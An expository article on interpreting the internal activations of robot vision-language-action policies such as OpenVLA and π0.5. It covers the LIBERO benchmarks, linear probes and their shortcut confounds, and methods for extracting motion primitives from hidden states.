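# Interpreting the internal representations of robot policies and extracting motion primitives from them

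## Robot policies, their internal activations and the idea of a motion primitive

A robot policy is a neural network that turns camera images and joint-sensor readings, often together with a written instruction, into movement. Most current policies learn by imitation. People guide the robot through a task many times by remote control, and training adjusts the network until its output for the recorded images matches the movements those people made. Nobody specifies a plan or path for the robot. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with classical robotics, where engineers work from explicit models of kinematics, dynamics and control.

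Interpretability research on robot policies tries to recover some understanding of how a policy works after it has been trained. Researchers record the policy's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes between image and movement, search them for structure, and edit them while the robot runs. They look for structures such as motion primitives. A motion primitive is a unit of movement, such as "align above the object" or "carry to the goal", that recurs across tasks, has a beginning and an end, and combines with other units. A policy built from such units should be easier to predict in an unfamiliar kitchen than one that has stored a separate path for every training scene.

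### The alphabet soup task

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 130 simulated manipulation tasks, each with 50 human demonstrations. One task's instruction is "Pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket". The simulator checks the scene against a logical condition of the form In(A, B), so a rollout (one complete attempt at the task) succeeds once the soup is in the basket, regardless of how the arm moved it there.

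LIBERO groups its tasks by what changes between them. The soup task belongs to LIBERO-Object, where the robot puts a different grocery item in the same basket in each of ten tasks. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) lists ketchup, milk and butter among the other items. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, but must choose between two identical bowls by their location. LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and their layout fixed and changes what the robot should do with them. Another 100 tasks mix these kinds of variation, and ten of them, called LIBERO-Long, require several steps in a row.

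Simulated tables are tidy, and researchers who need real scenes usually use the dataset from *DROID* (2024), which contains 76,000 demonstrations (350 hours) on real robot arms, from 564 scenes in 52 buildings. This variety makes the dataset hard to fit. *OpenVLA* (2024) reports that its policy's accuracy on DROID stayed low throughout training, and the team dropped the dataset for the final third of the run.

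Fine-tuned policies often succeed in more than 90% of rollouts on LIBERO. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) describe a policy that put the soup into the basket on command, as in the demonstrations. When they moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the soup ended up on the floor. We cannot tell from a successful rollout whether the network has a unit for carrying an object to a basket or only a path to the basket's original position.

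### One control step in OpenVLA

OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy made by training a pretrained vision-language model to output robot actions. It was trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. At each step it receives one camera image and the instruction. It keeps no earlier images (*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, 2025), so anything it computes about the task's progress has to come from the current image.

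The policy splits the 224 by 224 pixel image into small patches. Two pretrained image encoders convert each patch into vectors: DINOv2 contributes mainly spatial detail, and SigLIP mainly meaning. A small network called the projector then maps these vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The mapped patches and the word pieces of the instruction form one sequence, and each element of it is called a token. The whole sequence passes through Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

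OpenVLA then outputs seven more tokens, one after another. *LLaDA-VLA* (2025), which uses the same format, explains that three represent a change in position, three a change in rotation, and one the state of the gripper. Each token corresponds to one of 256 bins. For each dimension, OpenVLA divides the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training actions into equal bins, so that a few extreme movements cannot stretch them. If that range ran from −1 to 1, each bin would be 2/256, or about 0.008, wide. OpenVLA reuses the 256 least used tokens in the language model's vocabulary to represent the bins, so the model needs no new output layer. The arm executes the movement, the camera delivers the next image, and the computation repeats, about six times a second on a consumer graphics card.

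Between input and output lie 32 transformer layers, and at every token position each layer computes a vector of 4,096 numbers, according to the model description in *ROCKET* (2026). Such a vector is an activation. The layers do not replace one another's results; they add to them. Write $h_\ell$ for the vector at one position after layer $\ell$. Leaving out some rescaling, the next layer computes

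$$h' = h_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}(h_\ell), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = h' + \mathrm{FFN}(h').$$

The attention part brings in information from other positions in the sequence, such as the image patches that show the soup, and the feed-forward part (FFN) processes each position separately. The running sum $h$ is called the residual stream. After 32 layers, it is the original token's vector plus 64 additions, and the model computes its next action token from this sum. An individual coordinate among the 4,096 may have no meaning on its own, because a network can represent more features in a vector than the vector has dimensions (superposition).

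Because everything is a sum, an edit has a simple form. Häon and colleagues write the feed-forward part as

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i,$$

where the vectors $w_i$ are fixed after training and the strengths $f_i(x)$ depend on the input. Setting one strength to a chosen value $\alpha$ shifts the residual stream by $(\alpha - f_i(x))\,w_i$, and every later layer receives the shifted vector.

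Häon and colleagues looked for a shift from representing objects in the early layers to representing movement in the last ones. They translated each fixed vector $w_i$ into the vocabulary entries it promotes most. In both OpenVLA and a version of π0, another VLA, action tokens made up at least a few per cent of these top entries in every layer and were most common in the last. Many of the other vectors still promoted groups of related ordinary words, at about the same rate as before robot training. These findings are about weights, and the one about word groups relies on human judgement of what counts as a pattern in ten randomly chosen vectors per layer. Still, they suggest that a researcher cannot count on finding everything related to movement at one depth.

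### How π0.5 generates movement

The second design that matters for later results gives the two jobs to separate networks. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language backbone of 18 layers with vectors of 2,048 numbers, and an action expert, a smaller transformer that also has 18 layers but uses vectors of 1,024 numbers and has about 300 million parameters. The expert attends to the backbone, but the backbone never attends to the expert. An edit in the backbone can therefore alter the movement directly, while an edit in the expert can affect the backbone only by making the arm move differently, which changes the next image. *π*0.6* (2025) presents a later model with the same arrangement and an expert of 860 million parameters.

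The expert does not pick bins. It produces an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions with continuous values, by a method called flow matching. Let $A$ be the chunk a person demonstrated and $\omega$ a chunk of the same size filled with random numbers. Training mixes the two,

$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\omega, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1,$$

so that $\tau = 0$ gives pure noise and $\tau = 1$ the demonstration. As $\tau$ grows, the mixture changes at the constant rate $A - \omega$. The expert learns to predict this rate from the mixture and the observation $o$; call its prediction $v(A^{\tau}, o)$. When the robot runs there is no demonstration to look at. The policy draws fresh noise and takes ten steps,

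$$A^{\tau + 0.1} = A^{\tau} + 0.1\, v(A^{\tau}, o).$$

With a perfect prediction, ten steps of a tenth of $A - \omega$ would lead exactly from $\omega$ to $A$. In practice several movements usually fit the same image: the arm could go round the ketchup on either side. The early steps then head for an average of them, and the later ones settle on one. (Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, where this procedure first appears, print the training target with the opposite sign, noise minus action, which does not fit their own update rule.)

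According to *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), chunks make successive movements more consistent with one another. They also let the robot keep moving between images. In the π0 paper, which uses chunks of 50 actions, arms that run at 20 actions a second execute 16 actions (0.8 seconds of movement) before the policy receives new images, and robots that run at 50 actions a second execute 25 (0.5 seconds). These numbers depend on the trained version rather than the architecture. The π0.5 variant for LIBERO in *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) predicts ten actions of seven numbers each and replans after executing five.

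The two designs pose different problems for reading activations. In OpenVLA, words, image patches and actions share one residual stream, and each of the seven action tokens depends on the ones before it, so an edit that changes the sideways displacement can change the six tokens after it. Because the actions are binned, a small disturbance either leaves a value unchanged or moves it into the next bin. π0.5 handles movement in a separate expert, but that expert runs ten times for every chunk. With fifty actions, 18 layers and ten passes, about a second of motion produces 9,000 activation vectors, and a researcher has to decide which of them to read. OpenVLA-OFT, a variant also used in later experiments, keeps OpenVLA's single backbone but outputs continuous actions directly.

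### Judging an edit by running the robot

Many of the methods for this work come from research on language models, where a researcher can read the sentences that activate a feature, edit the feature, and read what the model writes next. A robot policy outputs a list of numbers instead of text. A command to move down one centimetre and leave the gripper unchanged could be part of reaching for a soup can or of lowering it into a basket, so a researcher can seldom tell from the output at one moment which action the robot is carrying out.

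Policies also run in closed loop, where each action changes the next observation, so small errors can accumulate. In the copy of LIBERO that *Libra-VLA* (2026) uses for training, 1,693 demonstrations contain 273,465 frames, or about 160 per demonstration. As a rough illustration, if an edit added a 1% chance of a task-ending error at each of 160 steps, and these errors were independent, only 20% of rollouts would avoid one. With a 0.1% chance, 85% would. An edit that looks negligible in a single prediction can therefore ruin the task. An edit that looks serious can also turn out to be harmless, because the policy may correct the deviation when it receives a new image.

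The loop also makes it harder to compare an edited rollout with an unedited one. After the first altered movement, the policy observes different scenes in the two rollouts. If its activations differ two seconds later, part of the difference comes from the edit and part from the arm's changed position. Rollouts also differ by chance, because flow matching starts from random noise and simulated objects start in slightly different positions. Häon and colleagues therefore fixed the random seeds of their simulated rollouts before comparing them. Where that is impossible, the only remedy is to run many rollouts. Liu and colleagues ran 20 per task, which gives a standard error of about 11 percentage points if the true success rate is 50%.

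Grant and colleagues therefore treat rollouts as the ground truth. They count a feature found in stored activations as part of the mechanism only if intervening on it has the expected effect on the running robot. Even then, the success rate alone can mislead. When they ran OpenVLA-OFT with an empty instruction, success fell from 98.8% to 12% on LIBERO-Goal, where the same scene allows ten different tasks, but only from 99.2% to 96% on LIBERO-Object, the suite with the soup task. This policy can apparently infer the target from the scene and hardly needs the word "soup". π0.5 did need the instruction, and its success on LIBERO-Object fell from 92% to 22% without it. Two policies with nearly the same score on the soup task can therefore differ in how much they rely on the instruction.

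### Where the idea of a motion primitive comes from

The idea of a motion primitive comes from both motor neuroscience and robotics. An arm has so many joints and muscles that it can reach for the same cup in countless ways. The Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein proposed that the nervous system simplifies this problem by recruiting muscles in groups. A muscle synergy is a pattern of activation across several muscles that follows a single command, and one muscle can belong to several synergies. Researchers extract synergies statistically, by approximating recordings from many muscles as combinations of a few patterns. They still dispute whether the nervous system stores these patterns as units or whether the patterns result from the task and the mechanics of the limb. Roboticists came to primitives through engineering, by building libraries of skills such as "grasp" and "place" that a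 planner calls in sequence. Formal mathematical models of such skills also exist.

Roboticists today use the word "primitive" loosely. Libra-VLA applies it to tasks, describing those of LIBERO-Spatial as one manipulation primitive under different layouts and those of LIBERO-Long as several primitives in sequence. π0.5, in its original form, first outputs a short text such as "pick up the plate" and then generates the matching movement. These steps resemble primitives, but Black and colleagues had annotators label the subtasks by hand and trained the model to predict the labels. Neither example shows whether the action expert contains one unit for picking up that serves plates, cups and soup cans alike.

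A pattern in behaviour and a unit in the network are different things, and the dispute over muscle synergies shows how easily people confuse them. If a machine only played back ten recorded arm paths, one for each grocery in LIBERO-Object, an observer could still divide every path into reach, grasp, carry and release. But the machine would hold ten separate recordings with no shared component. A policy that has memorised its demonstrations could look the same from outside.

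### Four tests for a primitive inside a network

The field has no agreed standard for when something inside a policy counts as a motion primitive. The four tests below are working criteria, and the evidence in the following sections is relevant to one or more of them.

1. It recurs across tasks and scenes. A "carry" unit should become active for soup, for milk, and for a bowl on its way to a plate on another table.
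2. It starts and stops at identifiable events, such as the gripper closing on the can or the can arriving above the basket.
3. Changing it changes that movement. Weakening the "carry" unit should disturb the carrying and leave the reach towards the can mostly alone, and a random edit of the same size should not do the same.
4. It still works in new places and new combinations. The arm should reach the basket after somebody has moved it, and carrying should work after a kind of grasp that never came before it in the training data.

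Many useful findings will meet some of these criteria but not others. A direction in activation space that makes the whole arm move faster may recur everywhere and respond well to editing, but it has no beginning or end, so it is not a motion primitive. The height of the gripper may be easy to read from the activations even if no later layer uses it, which only an edit would reveal. A unit can also respond reliably to every carry in the training scenes and still encode a route to one fixed point on the table, a possibility raised by the displaced basket.

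The requirement of clear events is the most open to objection. Muscle synergies overlap in time and vary in strength, so a neuroscientist would not expect them to switch on and off one at a time. The requirement better fits an engineer's library of skills, where one skill ends before the next begins. It is worth keeping because without clear boundaries we cannot tell when to intervene or what to put next in a sequence, but a unit that fails only this requirement may still be a real component of movement.

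Researchers have to apply the tests of recurrence and timing to the activations themselves and use the robot's visible path only to mark events. The other two tests require intervening in a running policy. Strong interventions provide little evidence of units, because overwriting every layer of the action expert would change any movement whether or not the expert contains them. Transfer is a matter of degree. A unit that still works when a basket is five centimetres to the left may fail in a different room, so a claim that it transfers needs to state how much the test scenes differ from the training scenes.

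## Reading positions, goals and actions with linear probes

A linear probe is a linear model that researchers train to predict a known quantity, such as the height of the gripper, from a policy's activations, without changing the policy. If the probe predicts the height correctly in episodes it wasn't trained on, the activations contain that information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Probes take little compute to train, but their scores are easy to overinterpret.

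### Fitting and testing a probe

The researcher first runs the policy, or feeds it recorded demonstrations, and stores one layer's activations for every frame along with the quantity of interest, which serves as the label. In simulation, labeling takes no extra work because the simulator already stores every object's position. Each frame produces one vector per token, and several of the studies below average these into a single vector $x$ (mean pooling). This reduces computation but discards where in the image a signal came from.

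For a continuous quantity $y$, ridge regression predicts $\hat y = w \cdot x + b$ and chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot x_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the weights small. Without it, a probe with 4,096 weights could fit chance patterns in a few dozen episodes. For a yes-or-no label, such as whether the gripper holds the can, logistic regression passes the same weighted sum through $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ to get a probability.

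Suppose a layer had only two coordinates, and four training frames gave the activations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) at gripper heights of 17, 15, 7 and 5 cm. With $\lambda = 1$, ridge regression gives $w = (4, 0.8)$ and $b = 11$. Now take three frames from a different episode, with activations (0.5, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, −0.5) and true heights of 14, 8 and 14 cm. The probe predicts 13.8, 7 and 14.6. The usual score is

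$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2},$$

where $\bar y$ is the mean height in the test frames. Here it is 1 − 1.4/24, or 0.94. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the probe does no better than the mean, and a negative score means it does worse.

As a control, we can shuffle the training labels and refit the probe to see how much of the test score the fitting procedure could achieve by itself. If we swap the labels of the first and third training frames, the weights become (0, 0.8) and the test score falls to −0.06. A real study would repeat the shuffle many times.

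Test frames have to come from whole episodes that the probe was not trained on. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so if a researcher splits the data frame by frame, the probe can do well by matching each test frame to the nearest training frame.

### Observability of positions and movements

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, borrow a term from control theory, where a system is observable if an engineer can work out its internal state from its outputs. They consider any measurable attribute $\xi(\tau)$ of a trajectory $\tau$, such as a commanded displacement or the kind of grasp. This quantity is observable at layer $\ell$ if a single map $f_\ell$, from an agreed class of maps, satisfies

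$$f_\ell(x_\ell) = \xi(\tau)$$

for every input in a given collection. The word "single" rules out a separate map for each scene. The class of maps matters too, since a flexible enough map could work out the gripper's height from any activation that still contains the image. Buurmeijer and colleagues therefore use linear maps, which makes their "observer" a linear probe. No fitted probe satisfies the equation exactly, so they treat its accuracy as graded evidence. They also allow a quantity to be observable at only some moments: early in a reach, it may not yet be settled how the robot will grasp the mug.

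They trained separate probes for each quantity and layer in four VLAs. π0, π0.5 and π0-FAST (a version of π0 that outputs action tokens) processed data from LIBERO and DROID, while OpenVLA processed BridgeData V2, another collection of real demonstrations. The probes read only the backbone, not the action expert. On a held-out 10% of the data, the probes at the best layer for each quantity recovered the gripper's position with $R^2$ between 0.81 and 1.00 and its orientation with $R^2$ between 0.53 and 0.99. Scores were much lower for the commanded movements. π0.5 had the highest average score for continuous quantities on both LIBERO and DROID.

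Position is, unsurprisingly, easier to read than movement. The camera shows the gripper, and some of these policies also receive joint measurements, so a probe may only be recovering information that entered the network a few layers earlier. The policy still has to compute the movement, and in π0 and π0.5 the action expert does much of that computation.

The movement scores also fell by about a third from LIBERO to DROID, while the position scores hardly changed. Buurmeijer and colleagues suggest that policies trained on LIBERO's uniform demonstrations learn a rigid mapping from position to movement. If so, a high score for movement in LIBERO partly reflects how predictable the demonstrations are. They add that movements recorded on real robots are noisier, which would lower the score regardless of what the network represents.

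It is less clear whether the architecture matters. In an abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Buurmeijer and colleagues described action features in OpenVLA as "poorly linearly separable" and those in π0.5 as accurately recoverable. In their revised paper, they report predictive information in both kinds of architecture, and a larger gap between simulated and real data than between architectures. I would not rank the two policies on this evidence, because OpenVLA had different data, only one camera image and labels for single steps rather than chunks.

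### Object relations and subgoals in OpenVLA

In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether OpenVLA's activations contain facts that a symbolic planner could use. They wrote functions that label each frame of LIBERO-Spatial with 224 statements about objects, such as "the bowl is on the plate", and 12 about the action. The action statements cover what the robot has grasped and what it should move towards next, so they are close to labels for motion primitives. For example, "should move towards the plate" is true roughly while the robot is carrying an object there.

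The data came from five successful episodes for each of the ten tasks. Lu and colleagues trained two logistic probes, one for objects and one for actions, on the embedding layer and on each of the 32 transformer layers. They kept whole episodes together when they split the data, and removed statements that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of frames. Accuracy was above 90% in most layers and much lower in the embedding layer. They expected statements about objects to become readable in earlier layers than statements about actions, but found no such order.

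These accuracies are hard to interpret without knowing how often each statement is true. A statement that is true in 5% of frames passes the filter, and a probe that always outputs "false" is right 95% of the time. Lu and colleagues compared layers with one another but not with a probe that always gives the same output, so the embedding layer is the only baseline that the later layers clearly beat. They also point out that their tasks were too uniform, because everything except the two bowls started in the same place and the destination was always the plate. A probe could therefore get "should move towards the plate" mostly right by detecting whether the gripper holds a bowl.

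### Predicting how the scene will change

A policy might also represent what is about to happen. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, looked for this with a different kind of label. They averaged the embedding of the camera image into a vector $e_t$ and trained probes to predict its change over the next $K$ steps,

$$\Delta e = e_{t+K} - e_t,$$

from OpenVLA's activations at step $t$. They chose the change because consecutive images are so similar that predicting $e_{t+1}$ itself would be trivial. The data covered 400 LIBERO episodes with 66,931 steps, split chronologically. The linear probes used Lasso, a relative of ridge regression that penalises the absolute size of the weights.

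The best probes reached a test $R^2$ of 0.09 to 0.18 for one step ahead and 0.52 to 0.67 for 30 steps ahead, depending on the suite. All 123 probes with a positive score beat versions trained on shuffled labels. Molinari and colleagues also trained probes on the embedding $e_t$ alone, to check whether the policy's layers add information beyond the image. The best probes with access to activations beat this baseline in every suite and at every horizon, although some confidence intervals overlapped. Small neural networks never did significantly better than linear probes.

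Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA has an implicit world model, meaning an internal representation of how the environment changes. Their results may only show that the activations encode the arm's position and next movement. Most of what changes in these scenes is the arm, so that information would already predict much of the change. The comparison with the image embedding is also uneven, because at 10 and 30 steps all the best probes received the embedding as well as the activations.

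A stronger test would ask what happens under movements that the policy does not choose. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, put this in mathematical form. An ordinary probe reads a quantity $\psi(x)$, such as the height of the soup can, in the current state $x$. Their version predicts its value after a candidate action chunk $u$. If $h(x)$ is the activation and $F_u(x)$ the state after the chunk, the condition is

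$$\psi(F_u(x)) = h(x) \cdot \gamma(u),$$

so the probe's weights $\gamma(u)$ depend on the action. Jeong and colleagues compute them from the chunk's signature, a list of integrals that record how much of each command the chunk contains and in what order.

The order matters when the robot lifts a can. Suppose the gripper closes at rate 1 for half a second, and the arm then rises at rate 1 for half a second. The can goes up. In the reverse order it stays on the table, although the totals are the same. One entry of the signature multiplies each moment of closing by the rising that comes after it,

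$$\int_{t_1 < t_2} u^{\text{close}}(t_1)\, u^{\text{rise}}(t_2)\, dt_1\, dt_2,$$

which gives 0.25 in the first order and 0 in the second.

Jeong and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the dynamics, there is a representation that makes such predictions arbitrarily accurate. The proof does not show that training a policy produces this representation. They also report that linear probes on OpenVLA-OFT were competitive with much more flexible nonlinear ones.

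### Goals in the backbone, positions in the expert

Grant and colleagues used linear probes to find where a policy represents its instruction. In the late layers of all five VLAs they studied, a probe identified the category of the prompt with over 99% accuracy. The prompts included correct, empty and negated instructions, which differ in length and wording, so a probe could tell many of them apart even if those layers did not represent their meaning. The result still shows that information about the prompt reaches the late layers, even in policies whose behaviour barely changes when the prompt does.

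Grant and colleagues compared the backbone with the action expert in policies that have both. In SmolVLA, a VLA with 450 million parameters, probes for the robot's true state scored 0.58 on the expert and 0.13 on the backbone, on a measure they call the oracle ratio. In π0.5, they used probes to classify the goal. Accuracy in the backbone rose from 56.4% at the first layer to 76.4% at layer 13, then fell to 68.9% at the last layer. In the expert, it stayed between about 62% and 66% across all layers.

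Grant and colleagues take this as evidence that the backbone selects the goal and the expert generates the movement, but the probes alone support only a tendency toward that division. The 14-point gap they report for π0.5 is between the backbone's best layer and the expert's last layer. The gap is 10 points between their best layers and about 6 between their last layers. The evidence about state and the evidence about goals also come from different policies.

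### How a probe can succeed without the concept

Demonstrations of one task follow nearly the same schedule, so elapsed time can predict many labels. For example, if the gripper in 160-frame episodes of the soup task always closes between frames 60 and 70 and opens between frames 140 and 150, a rule that answers "carrying" from frame 65 to frame 145 is wrong on at most about 10 frames. The rule is therefore roughly 94% accurate without any information about the can. OpenVLA has no clock, but the position of the arm can indicate how much time has passed.

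Grant and colleagues found that probes on the first layer of OpenVLA-OFT predicted the length of the whole episode with an $R^2$ of 0.845. The explanation is probably similar. A single frame shows which task the robot is doing, and tasks have typical lengths, so a probe can predict the length from the task even though the frame doesn't show it directly.

A fixed object creates the same problem in space. If the basket never moves, "the can is above the basket" and "the gripper is at this point on the table" are true in the same frames, so a probe trained on either label will also predict the other. Splitting the data by episode does not help, because the basket is in the same place in the test episodes. Researchers can separate the two labels by testing on scenes where they differ, for instance after moving the basket. To control for time, they can compare frames from the same moment in different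 episodes, or check whether a probe on the activations predicts better than a baseline given only the frame number.

Comparing a probe with one trained on shuffled labels cannot expose either problem. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to time and place as well as to the concept, so a probe that relies on a shortcut still easily outperforms one trained on shuffled labels. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained probes on π0.5 to predict the fraction of the episode that remained, using ten tasks from VLABench, another simulated benchmark. A linear probe on the first backbone layer reached an $R^2$ of 0.95, and even high-capacity nonlinear probes did far better with true labels than with shuffled ones. They then changed the noun in the instruction, for example from "pear" to "apple", without changing the images. Progress towards the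 new goal should have been close to zero, but the probe's output hardly changed.

Bhardwaj and colleagues call a quantity weakly decodable if a linear probe predicts it on new data of the same kind, and strongly decodable if the same probe stays correct after someone changes the inputs that the quantity depends on. To meet the stricter standard, they retrained a probe at layer 10, labelling swapped instructions as no progress. The probe now responded to the noun in the instruction, but its $R^2$ on ordinary episodes fell to 0.33.

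The retrained probe may not describe the policy better. In a separate test, π0.5 still reached for the original fruit in all ten episodes where the noun was swapped. The first probe's estimate therefore matched the robot's actual behavior, while the retrained probe's estimate was closer to the instructed behavior.

### Information that the policy does not use

The residual stream can carry details of the image to the last layer even if they don't affect the output. A probe finds the weighted sum of activations that best predicts the label, but later layers may respond to quite different sums. Buurmeijer and colleagues therefore treat observability and controllability as independent properties, and test controllability by editing activations.

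Bhardwaj and colleagues ran such a test for progress by shifting the first layer's activations along the probe's direction, enough to change the probe's output by 0.2. Separate probes on the later layers showed no change, and the resulting actions did not resemble those from the corresponding later moment of the demonstration. They acknowledge that this negative result is narrow, since they tested only one direction at one layer and one strength. The comparison with later actions could also miss a real effect, because the image still showed the arm in its old position and a policy that did use progress might have continued from there.

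Instead of shifting a quantity, a researcher can remove it by projecting out the probe direction:

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w .$$

In the earlier example, the activation (0.5, 1) becomes about (−0.17, 0.87). The weighted sum is now zero, so the probe predicts 11 cm for every frame. If the policy's actions then change, and removing a random direction has less effect, the policy probably depends on something along $w$. Grant and colleagues include this step in their method for probes that predict actions. If nothing changes, the conclusion is weaker, because other directions may hold the same information. Fitting a new probe to the edited activations shows whether they do.

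### Quantities that nobody has labelled

People chose the labels for every probe in these studies. Buurmeijer and colleagues list the need for labelled data as a limitation of their approach, and this limitation is serious for motion primitives. Lu and colleagues could look for "grasped" because they had written a function that detects it. If OpenVLA also had a unit for slowing down just before contact, or for tilting a bowl to clear the edge of a drawer, they would not have found it with their 236 statements.

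Labels also fix the boundaries between actions in advance. A probe trained on "carrying" learns to separate the frames where the annotator drew the line, even if the network represents lifting and sideways transport as two movements, or carrying and lowering as one. A high score therefore doesn't show that the network divides the movement in the same place. To find units that nobody has named, researchers have to start from the structure of the activations and then determine what each part corresponds to.

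## Discrete units from hidden states and learned codebooks

Researchers can look for unnamed units by cutting a policy's activity into pieces and checking whether the same pieces recur in other episodes. They can make the cuts after training or train a policy that has to pick its movements from a finite list. Both approaches draw on two older mathematical models of a primitive, one from robotics and one from reinforcement learning.

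### Two formal models of a primitive

A dynamic movement primitive is a spring and a damper that pull the arm to a goal, plus a learned force that shapes the path. For one coordinate $y$, such as the sideways position of the gripper, with start $y_0$ and goal $g$,

$$\tau \dot v = K(g - y) - D v + (g - y_0)\, f(s), \qquad \tau \dot y = v, \qquad \tau \dot s = -\alpha s .$$

The constants $K$ and $D$ set the stiffness of the spring and the strength of the damper, and $\tau$ stretches or compresses the movement in time. The phase $s$ replaces a clock, decaying from 1 towards 0. The force is a weighted mixture of bumps $\psi_i$ that peak at different phases,

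$$f(s) = \frac{\sum_i \psi_i(s)\, w_i}{\sum_i \psi_i(s)}\; s ,$$

and ordinary regression can find the weights $w_i$ from a single demonstration.

Because $f$ shrinks with $s$, only the spring and damper matter by the end, and the arm settles at $g$ whatever the weights are. With $K = 100$, $D = 20$, $\tau = 1$ second and no learned force, 4% of the distance remains after half a second and 0.05% after one second. *Dynamic Movement Primitives in Robotics* (Saveriano, Abu-Dakka and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes these primitives as stable dynamical systems. If somebody moves the basket five centimetres and the controller receives the new $g$, the same weights produce a path of the same shape that ends at the new place. The equations don't process camera images, so something else has to supply $g$. Roboticists still use such models widely. *Movement Primitives in Robotics* (2026) surveys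 work that includes robots that pluck tea and push aside obstacles to reach fruit.

In reinforcement learning, an option consists of a set of states $I$ where it may start, a policy $\pi$ that produces the movements while it runs, and a stopping rule $\beta(x)$ that gives the probability of ending in state $x$. An option for carrying could start in any state where the gripper holds the can, and stop with probability 1 once the can is above the basket. An option therefore has the explicit beginning and end that a dynamic movement primitive lacks, but whether it still works when the basket is moved depends on $\pi$.

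Engineers can write both kinds of primitive by hand, but learning them is harder. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, note that methods for learning options directly from reward often converge to degenerate options. The word "skill" is also used much more broadly than these definitions. The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) lists options and primitives as one sense among several, alongside networks that take a latent code as input and packaged behaviours that a user starts with one tap.

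### Cutting hidden states into segments

The simplest way to extract discrete units from a trained policy is to record its hidden vector $h_t$ at each time step and group the vectors with k-means clustering. This method chooses $k$ centres and assigns each vector to the nearest one, to minimise the total squared distance between vectors and their centres. Consecutive steps with the same assignment form a segment, and a cluster whose segments recur across episodes is a candidate primitive.

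Clustering groups moments by where the hidden state is. A switching linear model groups them by how it changes:

$$h_{t+1} = A_{m_t} h_t + b_{m_t} + \varepsilon_t , \qquad m_t \in \{1, \dots, M\}.$$

Each mode $m$ has its own matrix and offset, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating which mode was active at each step and refitting each mode's dynamics to the steps that probably belong to it. Becker-Ehmck, Peters and van der Smagt (2019) explain in *Switching Linear Dynamics for Variational Bayes Filtering* that a set of linear systems can approximate a complicated one well if we break its behaviour at the right points. Roboticists mostly apply these models to the robot itself. For example, *Learning Compliant Stiffness by Impedance Control-Aware Task Segmentation and Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2023) uses such a model with the robot's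 states and control inputs to divide a task into segments.

Clustering hidden states and fitting a switching model to them can produce different boundaries. For example, a hidden coordinate might rise by 1 at every step of a carry, from 0 to 10, and halve at every step after the release, to 5, 2.5 and 1.25. The best division into two clusters puts the boundary between 4 and 5, which splits the carry in half and groups its first steps with the last steps after the release. A switching model with the rules $h_{t+1} = h_t + 1$ and $h_{t+1} = 0.5\,h_t$ would put the boundary at the release.

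Both methods return discrete units whether or not any exist. K-means returns $k$ clusters even for a perfectly smooth path, and the clusters may only follow elapsed time, a confound that also misleads probes. In a policy without memory, such as OpenVLA, activations at one step affect those at the next only through the arm and the camera image, so a switching model describes the whole control loop rather than the network alone. The fit is easier to interpret in a recurrent network, which passes its hidden state directly from one step to the next.

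### The virtual rodent

*Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues, 2019) used methods from neuroscience to study a recurrent network that controlled a simulated rat with 38 actuated degrees of freedom. The network had learned four tasks by reinforcement learning: running along a corridor with gaps, collecting orbs in a maze, climbing out of a hilly bowl, and touching a ball twice, 800 milliseconds apart. A recurrent "core" processed vision and body sensing and fed one to three recurrent "policy" layers, which produced the movement.

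They did not cluster the hidden states. They described the rat's posture and motion with numerical features, sorted the time points into 50 clusters by those features, and averaged each layer's activity within every cluster. The dot products between these averages form a 50 by 50 table $P$ that records which behaviours have similar activity. To compare it with the table $Q$ from another layer or another task, they used centred kernel alignment, which for suitably centred data is

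$$\mathrm{CKA}(P, Q) = \frac{\sum_{ij} P_{ij} Q_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} P_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} Q_{ij}^2}} .$$

It equals 1 when the tables are proportional.

For behaviours that occurred in more than one task, the policy layers' tables were relatively similar across tasks, while the core's differed. During running, the policy units peaked in a fixed order that was largely the same across tasks. Networks with a single policy layer shared more between tasks than deeper ones did, which suggests that limited capacity encourages reuse. These results are good evidence of recurrence but weaker evidence of separate units, because the 50 categories came from the rat's movement and the researchers chose their number, so even a network with no internal boundaries would yield a 50 by 50 table.

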